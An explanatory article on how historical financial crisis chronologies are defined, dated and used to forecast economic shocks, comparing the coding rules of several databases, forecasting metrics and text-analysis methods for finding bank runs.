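# Historical Financial Crises as Data for Forecasting Economic Shocks and Their Social Costs

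## What a crisis dataset is and what forecasters use it for

A financial crisis is a breakdown in a country's banks, its currency or its government's ability to borrow, severe enough to hurt the wider economy. A crisis dataset is a table of when such breakdowns began, by country and year, usually with columns for economic conditions before and after. Economists compile these tables from histories, newspapers, official reports and market prices. They pool data from many countries because no single country has had enough crises to learn from. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) counts 164 banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases, and only five countries had more than two.

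### Banking, currency and sovereign debt crises

In a banking crisis, losses or withdrawals leave many of a country's banks unable to continue without state help. Sweden had one in the early 1990s, when property prices fell after banks had lent heavily against property. In 1992 the government guaranteed the debts of the whole banking system. Economists call such a crisis systemic to distinguish it from the failure of individual banks. Laeven and Valencia leave out the three American regional banks that failed in 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank, because early intervention stopped the runs from spreading.

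A currency crisis is a steep, fast fall in the value of a country's money, typically after investors sell it faster than the central bank can buy it back. Thailand gave up its fixed exchange rate in July 1997, and within about six months the baht had lost roughly half its value against the dollar. In a sovereign debt crisis, a government fails to pay its creditors on time or makes them accept less than it promised. Argentina stopped paying most of its bondholders at the end of 2001.

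In *Financial Crises*, Claessens and Kose add a fourth type, the sudden stop, in which foreign lending to a country abruptly dries up. They note that researchers can identify currency crises and sudden stops by applying a numerical rule to published statistics, but usually need judgement to identify banking and debt crises.

Currency crises are by far the most common type. *A new comprehensive database of financial crises* (Nguyen et al., 2022) lists 414 of them between 1970 and 2019, compared with 151 systemic banking crises. In an earlier edition of their database, Laeven and Valencia found that sovereign debt crises typically had the largest output losses, followed by banking crises and then currency crises.

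Different types of financial crisis often occur together. Banks hold their own government's bonds, so a government default can ruin them, and a government that rescues its banks may borrow more than it can repay. VoxEU's *Financial crises* treats two crises as coinciding if they start within three years of each other, and concludes that the overlap between banking and sovereign crises makes it hard to determine which causes which.

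### From a chronology to a table

A crisis chronology lists crises by country and date. To turn it into data, a researcher creates a row for each country in each year, called a country-year, and marks it 1 if the chronology dates the start of a crisis to that year and 0 otherwise. Without the rows for years without a crisis, researchers couldn't tell whether the conditions that came before crises were just as common when nothing went wrong.

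Here is such a table for three imaginary countries over five years. The fourth column is a predictor, the rise in private debt over the previous three years, and the last column is the outcome a forecaster would try to predict from it.

| Country | Year | Crisis onset | Three-year rise in private debt (points of GDP) | Onset within the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
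| A | 3 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| A | 4 | 1 | 13 | unknown |
| A | 5 | 0 | 4 | unknown |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1 | unknown |
| B | 5 | 0 | 2 | unknown |
| C | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 13 | unknown |
| C | 5 | 0 | 10 | unknown |

Country A's crisis begins in year 4. Year 5 gets a 0, even though the banks may still be in serious trouble, because the third column marks only the onset. One onset in 15 country-years gives a base rate of about 7 percent. Real samples are larger and have lower base rates. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) used 1,281 country-years from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016 and had a base rate of 4.0 percent. A forecaster who knew only that a country belonged to that sample should have put the chance of a crisis starting in any given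 year at one in 25.

The forecast horizon is the length of time a forecast covers, here two years. Greenwood and colleagues mostly look three years ahead. Their data has crisis onsets in Sweden in 1991 and 2008, so at that horizon Sweden's outcome column is 1 from 1988 to 1990 and from 2005 to 2007. A longer horizon gives a crisis more time to occur, which raises the base rate and makes the forecast less exact. It also makes more rows at the end of the sample unusable, because their outcomes are not yet known (these are the unknowns in the table). Greenwood and colleagues have crisis dates up to 2016 but make their last forecast in 2012, so they can check every forecast up to four years out.

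The forecaster now looks for a rule that connects the predictor to the outcome. One such rule sounds the alarm when debt has risen by more than 10 points. On the rows with known outcomes, it catches both of country A's pre-crisis years and is wrong only once, on country C in year 3. But those rows are the training data, the observations used to build the rule, and the forecaster chose the number 10 after seeing their outcomes. An out-of-sample test applies the finished rule to observations that were not used to build it.

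The best test of a forecasting model uses years later than those it was trained on. Crises come in international waves, so training data on Britain in 2007 already contain much of the information about Denmark in 2007.

Even then, later information can leak in, a problem called look-ahead bias. If "fast" debt growth means the top fifth of all growth rates recorded between 1950 and 2016, a forecaster in 1985 could not have known the cutoff. Greenwood and colleagues set their main cutoffs this way, then recalculated them using only past data and got similar results.

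### Hits, misses and false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a model gives a yes-or-no crisis forecast, one year ahead, for each of 1,000 country-years, and a crisis follows in 40 of them.

| | Crisis begins | No crisis begins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 24 hits | 96 false alarms | 120 |
| No alarm | 16 misses | 864 correct silences | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of crises that followed an alarm (24 of 40, or 60 percent). The true negative rate is the share of non-crisis years with no alarm before them (864 of 960, or 90 percent). Precision is the share of alarms followed by a crisis within the stated period (24 of 120, or 20 percent). The percentage of correct forecasts is nearly useless here, because a model that never sounded an alarm would be right 96 percent of the time.

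A model can look good on the first two measures and still be wrong in four alarms out of five. The reason is the base rate. Writing *b* for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and TNR for the true negative rate,

precision = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *b*)).

When *b* is 4 percent, this gives a precision of 20 percent. If crises began in 20 percent of country-years, the same model would have a precision of 60 percent. Precision figures from samples with different base rates are therefore not directly comparable.

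When a forecast horizon spans several years, more than one alarm can precede the same crisis. Denmark met one of Greenwood and colleagues' warning criteria in 2005, 2006 and 2007, and its crisis came in 2008. All three alarms count as correct when calculating precision, but they count as only one predicted crisis in the true positive rate, so that a single long boom is not treated as three successes.

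All these figures also depend on where the forecaster sets the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more crises but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the share of calm observations that set off an alarm at each threshold.

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pre-crisis observation than to a randomly chosen calm one. In the table of three countries, the two pre-crisis rows have debt growth of 11 and 15, and the seven rows known to be calm have 6, 2, 3, 3, 5, 9 and 12. The pre-crisis row has the higher debt growth in 13 of the 14 possible pairs, so the AUC is 13/14, or about 0.93. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Because the AUC always compares one row of each kind, it doesn't reflect how rare crises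 are, and a model with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alarms.

### Frequency, severity and advance warning

Forecasters use these data to estimate how often crises occur, how much damage they do, and whether one is coming. Estimating frequency requires only a complete set of country-years with the crisis onsets marked. Estimating severity requires a record of what happened afterwards to output, public debt, jobs and health. Multiplying frequency by severity gives a rough expected cost. For example, if a crisis begins in 4 percent of country-years and costs 10 percent of a year's GDP, a country should expect to lose 0.4 percent of GDP a year on average. This estimate is one way to judge how much prevention is worth.

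Advance warning is the most ambitious of the three aims because it requires predictors whose values before crises differ from those in ordinary times, though it doesn't require certainty. Greenwood and colleagues treat the decision to act on a warning as a trade-off between acting when no crisis is coming and failing to act when one is. At a precision of 20 percent, there are four false alarms for every true one. Acting on every alarm is then worthwhile if the benefit in the one true case is more than four times the loss from acting needlessly once. Estimating those two amounts is a separate and harder problem.

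### Can anyone see a crisis coming?

Some of the people who know crises best have doubted that useful warning is possible. Hank Paulson, the US Treasury Secretary in 2008, said ten years later that crises are "unpredictable in terms of cause, timing, or the severity". Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York during the crisis and then succeeded Paulson at the Treasury, took the same line at the same event. As CNN (2018) reported, Geithner said that nobody could anticipate the full range of things that might break a financial system, and urged scepticism about anyone's ability to spot them and defuse them in time. (Greenwood and colleagues put Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, in this camp too. The remark they quote, though, describes the crisis as an old-fashioned run in new clothes, which is hardly a claim about forecasting.)

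Geithner (2016) argues in *Are We Safe Yet?* that crises come from "failures of imagination and memory", which better charts of warning indicators do not correct. He also argues that how far a panic spreads depends less on the first losses than on how many other firms people suspect might fail and on how governments respond. To predict the outcome, forecasters would also have to predict the government's response.

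Gary Gorton, an economist at Yale, describes a crisis as a sudden run in which holders of short-term bank debt that they had treated as money all demand cash at once. This debt took the form of private banknotes in the nineteenth century and deposits later, and in 2007 and 2008 it included repurchase agreements, which are very short loans secured on bonds. Gorton (2012), in *Some Reflections on the Recent Financial Crisis*, argues that crises tend to occur where data are lacking, because governments that had known beforehand which figures to collect would probably have understood the weakness and might have removed it. The crises that do happen are then disproportionately ones that existing statistics were not designed to detect.

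*Another Reason why Predicting Financial Crises is Hard* (Pepinsky, 2015) gives two further reasons from economic theory to doubt that crises can be forecast. First, if markets already use all available information, nobody should be able to foresee a large fall in prices, because investors who foresaw it would sell at once and bring it forward. Second, bank runs can be self-fulfilling, because a depositor who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. The same bank may therefore survive or collapse depending on what its depositors believe about one another, and those beliefs, unlike the bank's accounts, mostly can't be measured.

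The opposing view goes back to the American economist Hyman Minsky and the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who in the 1970s described crises as the natural end of credit booms. Good years lead lenders and borrowers to expect more good years, so lending grows and pushes up house and share prices. Higher prices make borrowers look richer and safer, so they can borrow more. Eventually the economy falls short of these expectations. Prices slip, borrowers with large debts have to sell, and their sales push prices down further. The shock that sets off the fall may be small and unforeseeable, but the boom takes years to build and shows up in ordinary statistics on debt and prices.

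Bocconi University's *If You Think Irishmen Are Red Haired...* describes how Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explain why such a regular pattern keeps surprising investors. They attribute the repeated surprise to the psychology of belief, particularly investors' neglect of risk. If they are right, someone watching the debt figures could predict a crisis that surprises nearly everyone in the market.

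The two camps are closer than the quotations suggest. Gorton counts it as an established fact that a credit boom typically precedes a crisis. In Money and Banking's *Interview with Timothy Geithner*, Geithner said that a truly systemic panic requires a long credit boom that leaves the financial system holding slow-to-sell assets funded by short-term borrowing, a condition he called "dry tinder". Paulson's claim concerns the cause, timing and severity of a particular crisis, so someone could accept all of it and still believe that the odds of a crisis rise steeply after a boom. The camps still disagree about whether the odds rise far enough, and early enough, for a government to act on them.

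The choice of policy depends partly on whether crises can be seen coming. People who think crises strike without warning tend to favour waiting, with strong emergency powers ready. On the Minsky and Kindleberger view, governments should restrain booms, for instance by raising interest rates or making banks fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money. Gorton and Zhang (2025), in *Why Financial Crises Recur*, take neither side. They think crises can be prevented, but by changing the rules for short-term debt, which requires no forecast. Their best American example is federal deposit insurance, which Congress passed in 1933 despite the Roosevelt administration's reluctance, and which gave the country's banks decades of calm.

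## How crises are defined and dated

A coding rule determines whether a country-year is recorded as a crisis (1) or not (0). It sets out what evidence researchers collect, what test the evidence must pass and what they record if it does. Bank trouble varies in severity, and a few economists, notably Christina and David Romer, grade it on a scale. Most chronologies, however, need a cut-off, which compilers define differently. Some read histories for accounts of failures and rescues. Others count government interventions, measure falls in bank share prices or check whether deposits shrank.

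### Failures and rescues in written accounts

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compiled one of the best-known crisis chronologies for their 2009 book *This Time Is Different*. Economists call it a narrative chronology because its dates come from written accounts rather than a statistical test. Reinhart and Rogoff mark a banking crisis when a run leads to the closure, merger or public takeover of at least one financial institution. If there was no run, they mark a crisis when the closure, merger, takeover or large-scale rescue of an important institution starts a string of similar cases at others. *Two Centuries of Systemic Bank Runs* (Jamilov, König and colleagues, 2026) reprints this definition next to those of other compilers.

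The definition contains no numbers. After a run, one institution of any size is enough for a crisis, at least on a literal reading. Without a run, the researcher has to decide which institutions were important and how many later cases make a string. This looseness allows Reinhart and Rogoff to start their data in 1800, long before anyone published the figures on bad loans that a stricter rule might require, but it also means that two people can read the same history and reach different answers.

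Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor also rely on written accounts, but for only 18 countries, starting in 1870. Their chronology is part of the Macrohistory Database, which collects long-run annual statistics, so each crisis date comes with figures for credit, output and prices in the same country. They look for major bank failures, panics, substantial losses, significant injections of new capital or significant government intervention. The definition joins these with "and/or", so one of them can suffice. It excludes failures of individual or small banks "without systemic implications", so the researcher has to judge which failures had such implications.

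### Distress plus a government response

Laeven and Valencia try to make the judgement more precise with numbers. They require significant distress in the banking system, in the form of runs, losses or liquidations, and significant government intervention in response to the losses. The crisis begins in the first year in which both conditions hold. An intervention is significant if it includes at least three of these six measures.

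| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Deposit freeze or bank holiday | The government restricts withdrawals or temporarily closes the banks |
| Nationalization | The state takes over systemically important institutions, or a majority stake in them |
| Restructuring costs | Public spending on repairing banks, mostly new capital, reaches 3 percent of GDP |
| Liquidity support | Emergency lending to banks exceeds 5 percent of their deposits and debts to nonresidents, and more than doubles from its pre-crisis level |
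| Guarantees | The state protects all bank liabilities, or extends protection beyond deposits; a higher deposit insurance limit does not count |
| Asset purchases | The central bank, treasury or a state agency buys bank assets worth at least 5 percent of GDP |

A banking system with very large losses counts as being in crisis even without the three measures. Losses are large enough if nonperforming loans, on which borrowers have fallen behind, exceed 20 percent of all loans and that share has at least doubled within three years. They are also large enough if banks holding at least 20 percent of the system's assets close, or if restructuring banks costs the government more than 5 percent of GDP.

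The second route is useful because a rule based only on government action could easily have missed a crisis like the one that began in Chad in 2015. Nonperforming loans there peaked at 31.5 percent of total loans, but the government spent only about 0.1 percent of GDP on restructuring and neither nationalized banks nor bought their assets.

Laeven and Valencia do not rely on losses alone, because bank losses are hard to measure, especially in poorer countries, and because a government's response can reduce them, delay them or move them to the public accounts. They count gross spending, without subtracting what the state recovers by selling bank shares or assets, because recoveries take years. They also say that the thresholds rest on judgement, and economic theory gives no reason to choose 5 percent of GDP over 4 or 6.

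Laeven and Valencia's list includes borderline cases, in which some indicators approached or crossed the thresholds but the country did not meet the definition. One is Sweden in 2008, where liquidity support peaked at 11.1 percent of deposits and foreign liabilities, well over the threshold, but restructuring cost only 0.2 percent of GDP. Greenwood and colleagues count it as a full crisis onset. Anyone who uses the list has to decide whether to code borderline cases as 1 or 0, and the choice will affect the base rate and the score of any model tested on the data.

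Laeven and Valencia found candidates for the latest edition by searching the text of IMF reports for words associated with bank distress, then checked the cases by hand. For each crisis they record the start year (and month where they can), the policies used, the public cost and the loss of output. They also record the end year, which forecasters need to keep continuing crises out of their sample of calm years. A crisis ends in the year before real GDP and real bank credit both begin at least two consecutive years of growth. They cap the duration at five years, reasoning that later movements in credit may have other causes, so an end date in the fifth year may reflect the cap rather than a recovery.

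The start dates are also somewhat uncertain. In the 2026 edition's list of new episodes, the crises in Angola and Ghana begin in 2015 and the one in the Republic of the Congo in 2018. In its main table of crisis dates, Angola's begins in 2016 and the other two in 2017. Researchers who use different sets of dates will therefore train their models on different pre-crisis years.

Using policy as evidence of a crisis makes the data depend partly on how the government responded. Governments sometimes ignore a crisis for years. Laeven and Valencia date Japan's crisis to November 1997, although its banks had been in trouble since the start of the decade. A government can also act so quickly that the distress never becomes large enough to count. Both cases appear as a 0 in the table, so a researcher who uses it to study whether intervention prevents crises risks circular reasoning.

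### Falls in bank shares

Shareholders take a bank's losses before its depositors and other lenders do. Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020), in *Banking Crises without Panics*, therefore assume that a serious banking crisis must involve a large fall in bank share prices. They collected share prices and dividends for individual banks, many by hand from old newspapers, and built bank indexes for 46 countries going back to 1870. They define a bank equity crash as a fall of more than 30 percent in a country's bank index in one year.

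Baron and colleagues define a crisis as either a crash in bank shares together with widespread bank failures, or a panic, in which creditors suddenly withdraw a great deal of funding from a significant part of the banking system. They don't count a crash alone, because bank shares can fall for reasons that have little to do with the health of banks. They identify crashes from share prices, and failures and panics from written accounts. According to Jamilov and colleagues, share prices are available to check about two thirds of the sample. The list has 224 crises and 192 panics, compared with 262 crashes.

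Baron and colleagues compared bank shares with the shares of nonfinancial companies to see whether bank shares carried information specific to banks. Falls in both were followed by lower GDP, but only falls in bank shares were followed by less bank lending relative to GDP. This is decent evidence that the index captures trouble in banking and not just a general decline in the stock market.

The main advantage of using prices to identify crises is that they can reveal crises without panics. Canada during the Great Depression, Spain from 1977 to 1982 and Japan from 1990 to 1996 all had severely damaged banks but no panic. In many such cases, creditors kept their money in the banks because regulators let weak banks keep operating or because people expected the state to support them. A researcher who searched only for runs would have recorded no crisis in any of those years.

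Using bank share prices also changes how crises are dated. In monthly data on more than a hundred crises, Baron and colleagues found that the panic came, on average, seven months after the bank index had fallen by 30 percent, though the gap is occasionally much longer. They generally date the start of a panic to the first year of negative bank share returns, which puts Norway's interwar panic in 1919 rather than 1923, the date given in written accounts.

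A four-year difference in a crisis's onset date can change all of the pre-crisis years a forecaster uses as evidence. At a three-year horizon, those years are 1916 to 1918 if the crisis began in 1919, but 1920 to 1922 if it began in 1923. A model trained on the first period would learn from different economic conditions than a model trained on the second.

Share prices can help identify banking crises only where banks have traded shares, and many banks still don't. In countries with small stock markets, which are often where most crises happen, a bank index may be a poor measure of the banking system's condition.

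### Runs and falling deposits

Deposit data are easier to find than share prices and usually cover all of a country's banks. Jamilov and colleagues use them to classify bank runs. They follow the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig in defining a run as a rush to withdraw money by depositors who expect their bank, whatever its size, to fail.

Jamilov and colleagues first look for a run in 667 written sources. A source has to mention a run, sudden withdrawals by depositors or something equally explicit. A phrase such as "drying up of liquidity" is too vague, because it could refer to wholesale funding, the money that banks borrow from one another and from large investors. They leave out wholesale runs, mainly because most countries have no consistent figures on them. They used language models to help find possible runs but classified them themselves. The resulting list has 405 episodes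 between 1800 and 2024, of which 214 appear in no earlier crisis chronology.

A run is then classified as systemic if the country's total retail deposits, those of households and nonfinancial firms, fell at any point from the year before the run to the year after it. It is also systemic if total deposits grew by less than 4 percent with a fall in either demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, or time deposits, which they have agreed to leave for a period. Of the 339 runs with deposit figures, 181 were systemic by this test and 158 were not.

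Neither a fall in deposits nor a bank run is enough on its own to identify a crisis. Deposits shrink in about one ordinary year in eight, for instance because of a recession or a change in interest rates. A run may drain one small bank without affecting the rest of the country.

The run on the Dutch bank DSB shows how the test works and where it is weak. In October 2009 a lawyer for aggrieved customers went on television and urged everyone to withdraw their money. DSB lost about a sixth of its deposits. Total deposits in the Netherlands still grew by 0.6 percent, but the run counts as systemic because time deposits fell by 5.4 percent.

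In September 1893, rumours about the Auckland Savings Bank's investments were already circulating when a woman stumbled outside a branch. A crowd gathered, other people mistook it for a run, and a real run began. New Zealand's deposits fell by 3.5 percent at around that time, so this run counts as systemic too. But the country was also in a wider banking crisis, and the fall may have had nothing to do with the run in Auckland. The test can establish that a run and a fall in deposits happened close together, but not that the run caused the fall.

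A second weakness is that the main test doesn't adjust deposits for inflation. Indonesia's 1997 crisis had the highest restructuring cost in Laeven and Valencia's table, at 56.8 percent of GDP. Jamilov and colleagues record a run there in the same year but classify it as non-systemic, because the recorded value of deposits still grew by more than 4 percent. Rapid inflation can push up that value even while depositors are withdrawing their money.

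In a supplement to an earlier version of the study, *Two Centuries of Systemic Bank Runs* (2025), the researchers repeated the analysis with inflation-adjusted deposits and with minimum falls of 5, 10 and 15 percent. The average economic damage after a systemic run was much the same. This is reassuring for estimating the average, but less so for forecasting, which requires the right label for each country-year.

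### March 2023 under each rule

The bank failures of March 2023 are a good test of these rules because they are recent and well documented. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to start-ups, had put much of its customers' money into US government bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The bank's attempt to raise money by selling shares alarmed customers, who withdrew $42 billion on March 9, nearly a quarter of its deposits. Signature Bank in New York lost about a fifth of its deposits over the next two days. At each bank, around 90 percent of deposits were above the insured limit.

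The American authorities protected all depositors at the two banks and opened a new lending facility for other banks. A third bank, First Republic, failed on May 1 despite help from eleven large banks, and JPMorgan Chase bought it. Together the three had held 2.0 percent of US bank deposits.

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, made up a much larger share of its country's banking system, with 14.2 percent of the system's assets. On March 15 its shares fell by nearly 25 percent after its largest shareholder ruled out putting in more capital. The Swiss National Bank lent the bank 168 billion francs, and UBS took it over with a state guarantee of 9 billion francs.

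Laeven and Valencia code neither country as having a systemic crisis. The American case is fairly clear under their rule because liquidity support peaked at about 1 percent of bank liabilities, the guarantees covered particular banks, not the whole system, and restructuring cost the taxpayer nothing. The failed banks were also far too small to reach the 20 percent threshold for closures.

Switzerland looks much closer to the 5 percent threshold. The central bank's loans were worth about 20 percent of GDP but only 4.5 percent of banking-system liabilities, because Swiss banks are so large relative to the economy. The 4.5 percent figure is a little uncertain because the definition divides liquidity support by deposits and debts to nonresidents, while Laeven and Valencia describe the figure as a share of total liabilities, which is normally a larger sum. If the proper base was a tenth smaller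 than the one they used, Switzerland reached the threshold.

The episode would not have counted as a crisis even if liquidity support had reached 5 percent instead of 4.5, because the rule requires three measures and liquidity support is only one. The state guarantee covered a single takeover, there were no restructuring outlays, and the authorities neither froze deposits nor nationalized the bank. Even if the takeover is treated as a closure, Credit Suisse's 14.2 percent of assets was below the threshold for closures.

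The treatment of borderline cases is harder to defend. Laeven and Valencia list Switzerland in 2008 as borderline, with liquidity support of 4.6 percent, restructuring costs of 1.1 percent of GDP and nonperforming loans of 0.5 percent, all below their thresholds. Swiss liquidity support was almost the same in 2023, when a globally important bank disappeared, yet that episode isn't listed even as borderline. The difference may be due to the restructuring costs in 2008, but no published threshold explains it.

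Jamilov and colleagues, by contrast, classify both runs as systemic. US deposits fell by 6.0 percent within the period their test covers. In Switzerland, total deposits fell by 1.6 percent and demand deposits by 18.7 percent. The US figure probably overstates the run's effect, because interest rates had risen steeply and savers had good reason to move money from bank accounts to money market funds whether or not they feared for their bank.

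Jamilov and colleagues use the same test to classify the American runs of 2007 and 2008, including those on Countrywide, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, as non-systemic because total deposits kept growing. Their method leaves out the wholesale runs that caused much of the damage in those years. They therefore record a systemic run in the United States in 2023 but none in 2008, while Laeven and Valencia record a systemic crisis starting in 2007 and none in 2023. Both teams apply their rules correctly, but they measure different things under similar names. A forecaster interested in crises like that of 2008 should not use the deposit test alone.

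The other three chronologies stop before 2023, so one can only infer from their definitions how they would classify that year's events. Reinhart and Rogoff's definition seems to cover the United States, where runs led the authorities to close banks. It probably also covers Switzerland, where heavy withdrawals ended in a state-supported merger. Under Jordà, Schularick and Taylor's definition, the failures count only if they had systemic implications. There is a strong case for including Switzerland because Credit Suisse was so large. The small share of deposits involved is a reason to exclude the United States, but officials there invoked a legal exception for systemic risk to protect uninsured depositors, which is a reason to include it.

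Under Baron and colleagues' rule, an episode can qualify as a crisis through a fall in bank share prices or through a panic. The price test requires a 30 percent fall over a year in an index of the country's banks, along with widespread bank failures. The one-day fall in Credit Suisse's shares therefore doesn't settle whether Switzerland met it. The three banks that failed in the United States held 2 percent of deposits, which hardly amounts to widespread failure, and Switzerland had one failure, though a very large one. The panic test requires withdrawals from a significant part of the banking system, and Credit Suisse was arguably a significant part of Switzerland's.

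In September 2008 depositors ran on the Bank of East Asia in Hong Kong. Baron and colleagues called it a "classic depositor run" but, as Jamilov and colleagues report, coded it as neither a crisis nor a panic because the regulator had acted quickly. The authorities in Washington and Bern also acted quickly, so Baron and colleagues might still not have coded the American and Swiss episodes as crises.

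A model's prediction of a crisis in Switzerland in 2022 would therefore count as correct under one list and as a false alarm under another.

### Coverage of the main chronologies

The lists also differ in how many countries and years they cover. A list that covers more will naturally contain more crises, so the numbers of episodes below are not competing estimates of the same total. The figures in the first, second and fourth rows come from Jamilov and colleagues' comparison.

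| Chronology | Rule in brief | Countries | Years | Episodes | Latest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and Rogoff | A run that ends in closure, merger or takeover, or a string of failures and rescues | 68 | 1800–2014 | 303 crises | Data to 2014 |
| Jordà, Schularick and Taylor | Major failures, panics, losses, new capital or intervention, with systemic implications | 18 | 1870–2020 | 88 crises | Version 6, data to 2020 |
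| Laeven and Valencia | Distress plus three of six policy measures, or very large losses | 156 in the 2018 edition | 1970–2025 | 164 crises, with borderline cases | May 2026 |
| Baron and colleagues | A 30 percent fall in bank shares with widespread failures, or a panic | 46 | 1870–2016 | 224 crises | 2021 |
| Jamilov and colleagues | A documented run; systemic if deposits also fell | 192 | 1800–2024 | 405 runs, 181 of them systemic | July 2026 |

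## Finding crises in reports and newspapers with text analysis

Most crisis chronologies depend on people reading many documents, which is slow and limits how many countries and banks a chronology can cover. Software can do part of this reading. The simplest programs count words associated with crises, while newer ones use language models to record what happened, where and when.

### Counting words

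In *The Complex Crises Database*, Bétin and Collodel (2021) counted words in 23,465 IMF documents on 181 countries from 1950 to 2019. Most are reports that IMF economists write after their regular talks with each government. Many of the early ones survive only as blotchy scans, so Bétin and Collodel first had to convert them to usable text.

They then compiled a dictionary of almost 700 expressions in 20 categories, such as banking crises, sovereign debt crises, epidemics and wars. They started by collecting the phrases the IMF had used for well-known crises. They counted these phrases to find other documents, collected more phrases from those, and repeated the process until the list stopped improving noticeably. A document's score in each category is the number of matches divided by the length of the text.

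This works for IMF documents because staff review every report and use fairly standard wording. Even so, identifying political crises required 60 expressions, because IMF economists tend to use euphemisms for them, such as "political atmosphere".

The score measures how much the IMF discussed a crisis, not whether one happened. Bétin and Collodel compared their sovereign debt category with a record of government debt in default. When any matching phrase counted as a crisis, the two agreed in 71 percent of country-years, but always coding "no default" would have matched the record in 53 percent.

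In 18 percent of country-years, the IMF discussed debt trouble but the government had no debt in default. Some of these were real scares, as in Spain, Italy and Portugal during the euro-area debt crisis. Discussion can also rise years before a default. In Argentina, discussion of a possible default rose sharply from 1982, but the recorded default began only in 1987. A forecaster who took the first burst of discussion as the onset would label the wrong years as pre-crisis.

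Laeven and Valencia avoid this problem by using word counts only to choose which cases to check by hand. For their 2026 edition, they searched IMF reports published since 2017 for about 250 terms. Some clearly indicate a crisis, such as "bank run" and "deposit freeze". Others, such as "recovery", "reserve" and "bank", must also appear in reports on healthy countries, so the selection depended on how often the terms appeared. For the manual check, they also used news articles and central bank publications.

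The update added 13 episodes, three of them borderline. Eight of the 13 began between 2014 and 2016, years the previous edition had already covered, so the update filled gaps as well as adding recent crises. When people check every candidate, a false alarm from the word count only adds some reading. The greater danger is that the shortlist might omit a crisis that IMF staff barely mentioned.

### Learning from labelled examples

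A trained classifier weights words using documents that people have already labelled, so no one has to choose the important words by hand, as the compiler of a dictionary must. *Identifying Financial Crises Using Machine Learning on Textual Data* (Chen, DeHaven and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier built at the Federal Reserve that detects crises as they happen and uses methods older than today's language models.

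Chen and colleagues took their labels from Christina and David Romer, who had graded financial distress in 24 countries from 0 to 15 by reading the *Economic Outlook*, a half-yearly report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They counted how often each of 881 words and word pairs appeared in each country's entry, then trained two standard algorithms on the entries from 1981 to 2004 to separate half-years graded 5 or higher from the rest. To limit look-ahead bias, they took the vocabulary from reports published before 1981, so that a term like "mortgage-backed securities" could not reveal the crisis of 2008.

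On reports from 2005 to 2012, the text model had an AUC of 0.91, against 0.80 for a model based on stock market volatility. With the threshold set to catch 55 percent of crisis half-years, the text model gave false alarms in fewer than 5 percent of calm ones.

This is a good result, but the Romers had graded the crises from the same reports that the software analysed. The test therefore shows that software can imitate their grading. This is useful for extending their list, but the software's output isn't independent evidence that a crisis took place. The test period also consisted largely of one worldwide crisis and its aftermath.

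News articles gave much weaker results. Chen and colleagues used about 20 million Reuters articles on economics and finance to try to match Laeven and Valencia's banking crises in 62 countries. The text model's AUC was only 0.62, compared with 0.80 for volatility. The countries and the crisis list had changed along with the text, so the use of news articles may not fully explain the weaker results. Coverage was uneven, though, with relatively few articles about countries in Africa and the Middle East.

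The model trained on OECD reports gave the United States a crisis probability of nearly 50 percent for the first half of 2020. Words such as "government" and "unemployment" raised the estimate, whereas in 2008 words about banks and credit had done so. Chen and colleagues regard this as evidence that the model can detect new kinds of financial crisis. But the model may simply have picked up the vocabulary of a severe recession, as Laeven and Valencia record no American banking crisis in 2020.

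### Bank runs in American newspapers

These methods give a score for a whole country, but in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to compile a database of runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934.

Official records from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises federally chartered "national" banks, show when a bank closed but not whether depositors had run on it first. Banks that survived a run and stayed open do not appear in lists of closures, so a database built from those lists would make it look as if every run ended in a closure.

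Newspapers did report runs that banks survived. The economists mainly used the Library of Congress's collection of digitized newspapers, which they narrowed down in stages.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Software splits scanned pages into articles and converts them to text | 372 million articles |
| A keyword search looks for combinations such as "bank" and "run" | 1.5 million articles |
| A cheap language model removes obvious mistakes | 801,000 articles |
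| A stronger model lists the banks, events and dates in each article | 269,000 articles describing 314,000 events |
| A program groups the events by bank and date, and three language models classify each group | 19,963 episodes between 1800 and 1963 |

*Using AI to Let History Speak About Bank Runs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), the economists' own summary, gives slightly different figures, with more than 374 million articles at the start and about a million after the keyword search.

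The keyword search ignores phrases such as "river bank" and "snow bank", but many irrelevant articles still get through, including reports of foreign and fictional runs. Language models are much better at removing these because they can use the context. They can also recognize a run in an article that describes depositors "clamoring for their money" without using the word "run". However, the language models only process articles that pass the keyword search, so the search also includes old-fashioned phrases such as "temporary embarrassment".

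Duplicate reports are a bigger problem. More than 1,000 articles cover the 1907 collapse of the Knickerbocker Trust Company in New York, and counting each as a separate event would greatly exaggerate the size of the panic. Correia and colleagues matched the bank names in the articles to their own list of American banks, then combined events at the same bank into one episode if they fell within a period of up to 365 days. This removes most duplicates, but it could also merge two separate runs on the same bank.

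Three language models, made by OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, then classified each episode using up to 25 articles. They judged whether there was a run, whether the bank stopped paying depositors, and whether it reopened or failed. The researchers used the majority answer and did a final manual review. They had instructed the models not to invent details or assume that an event took place in the newspaper's home town, and told them they had made the second mistake before.

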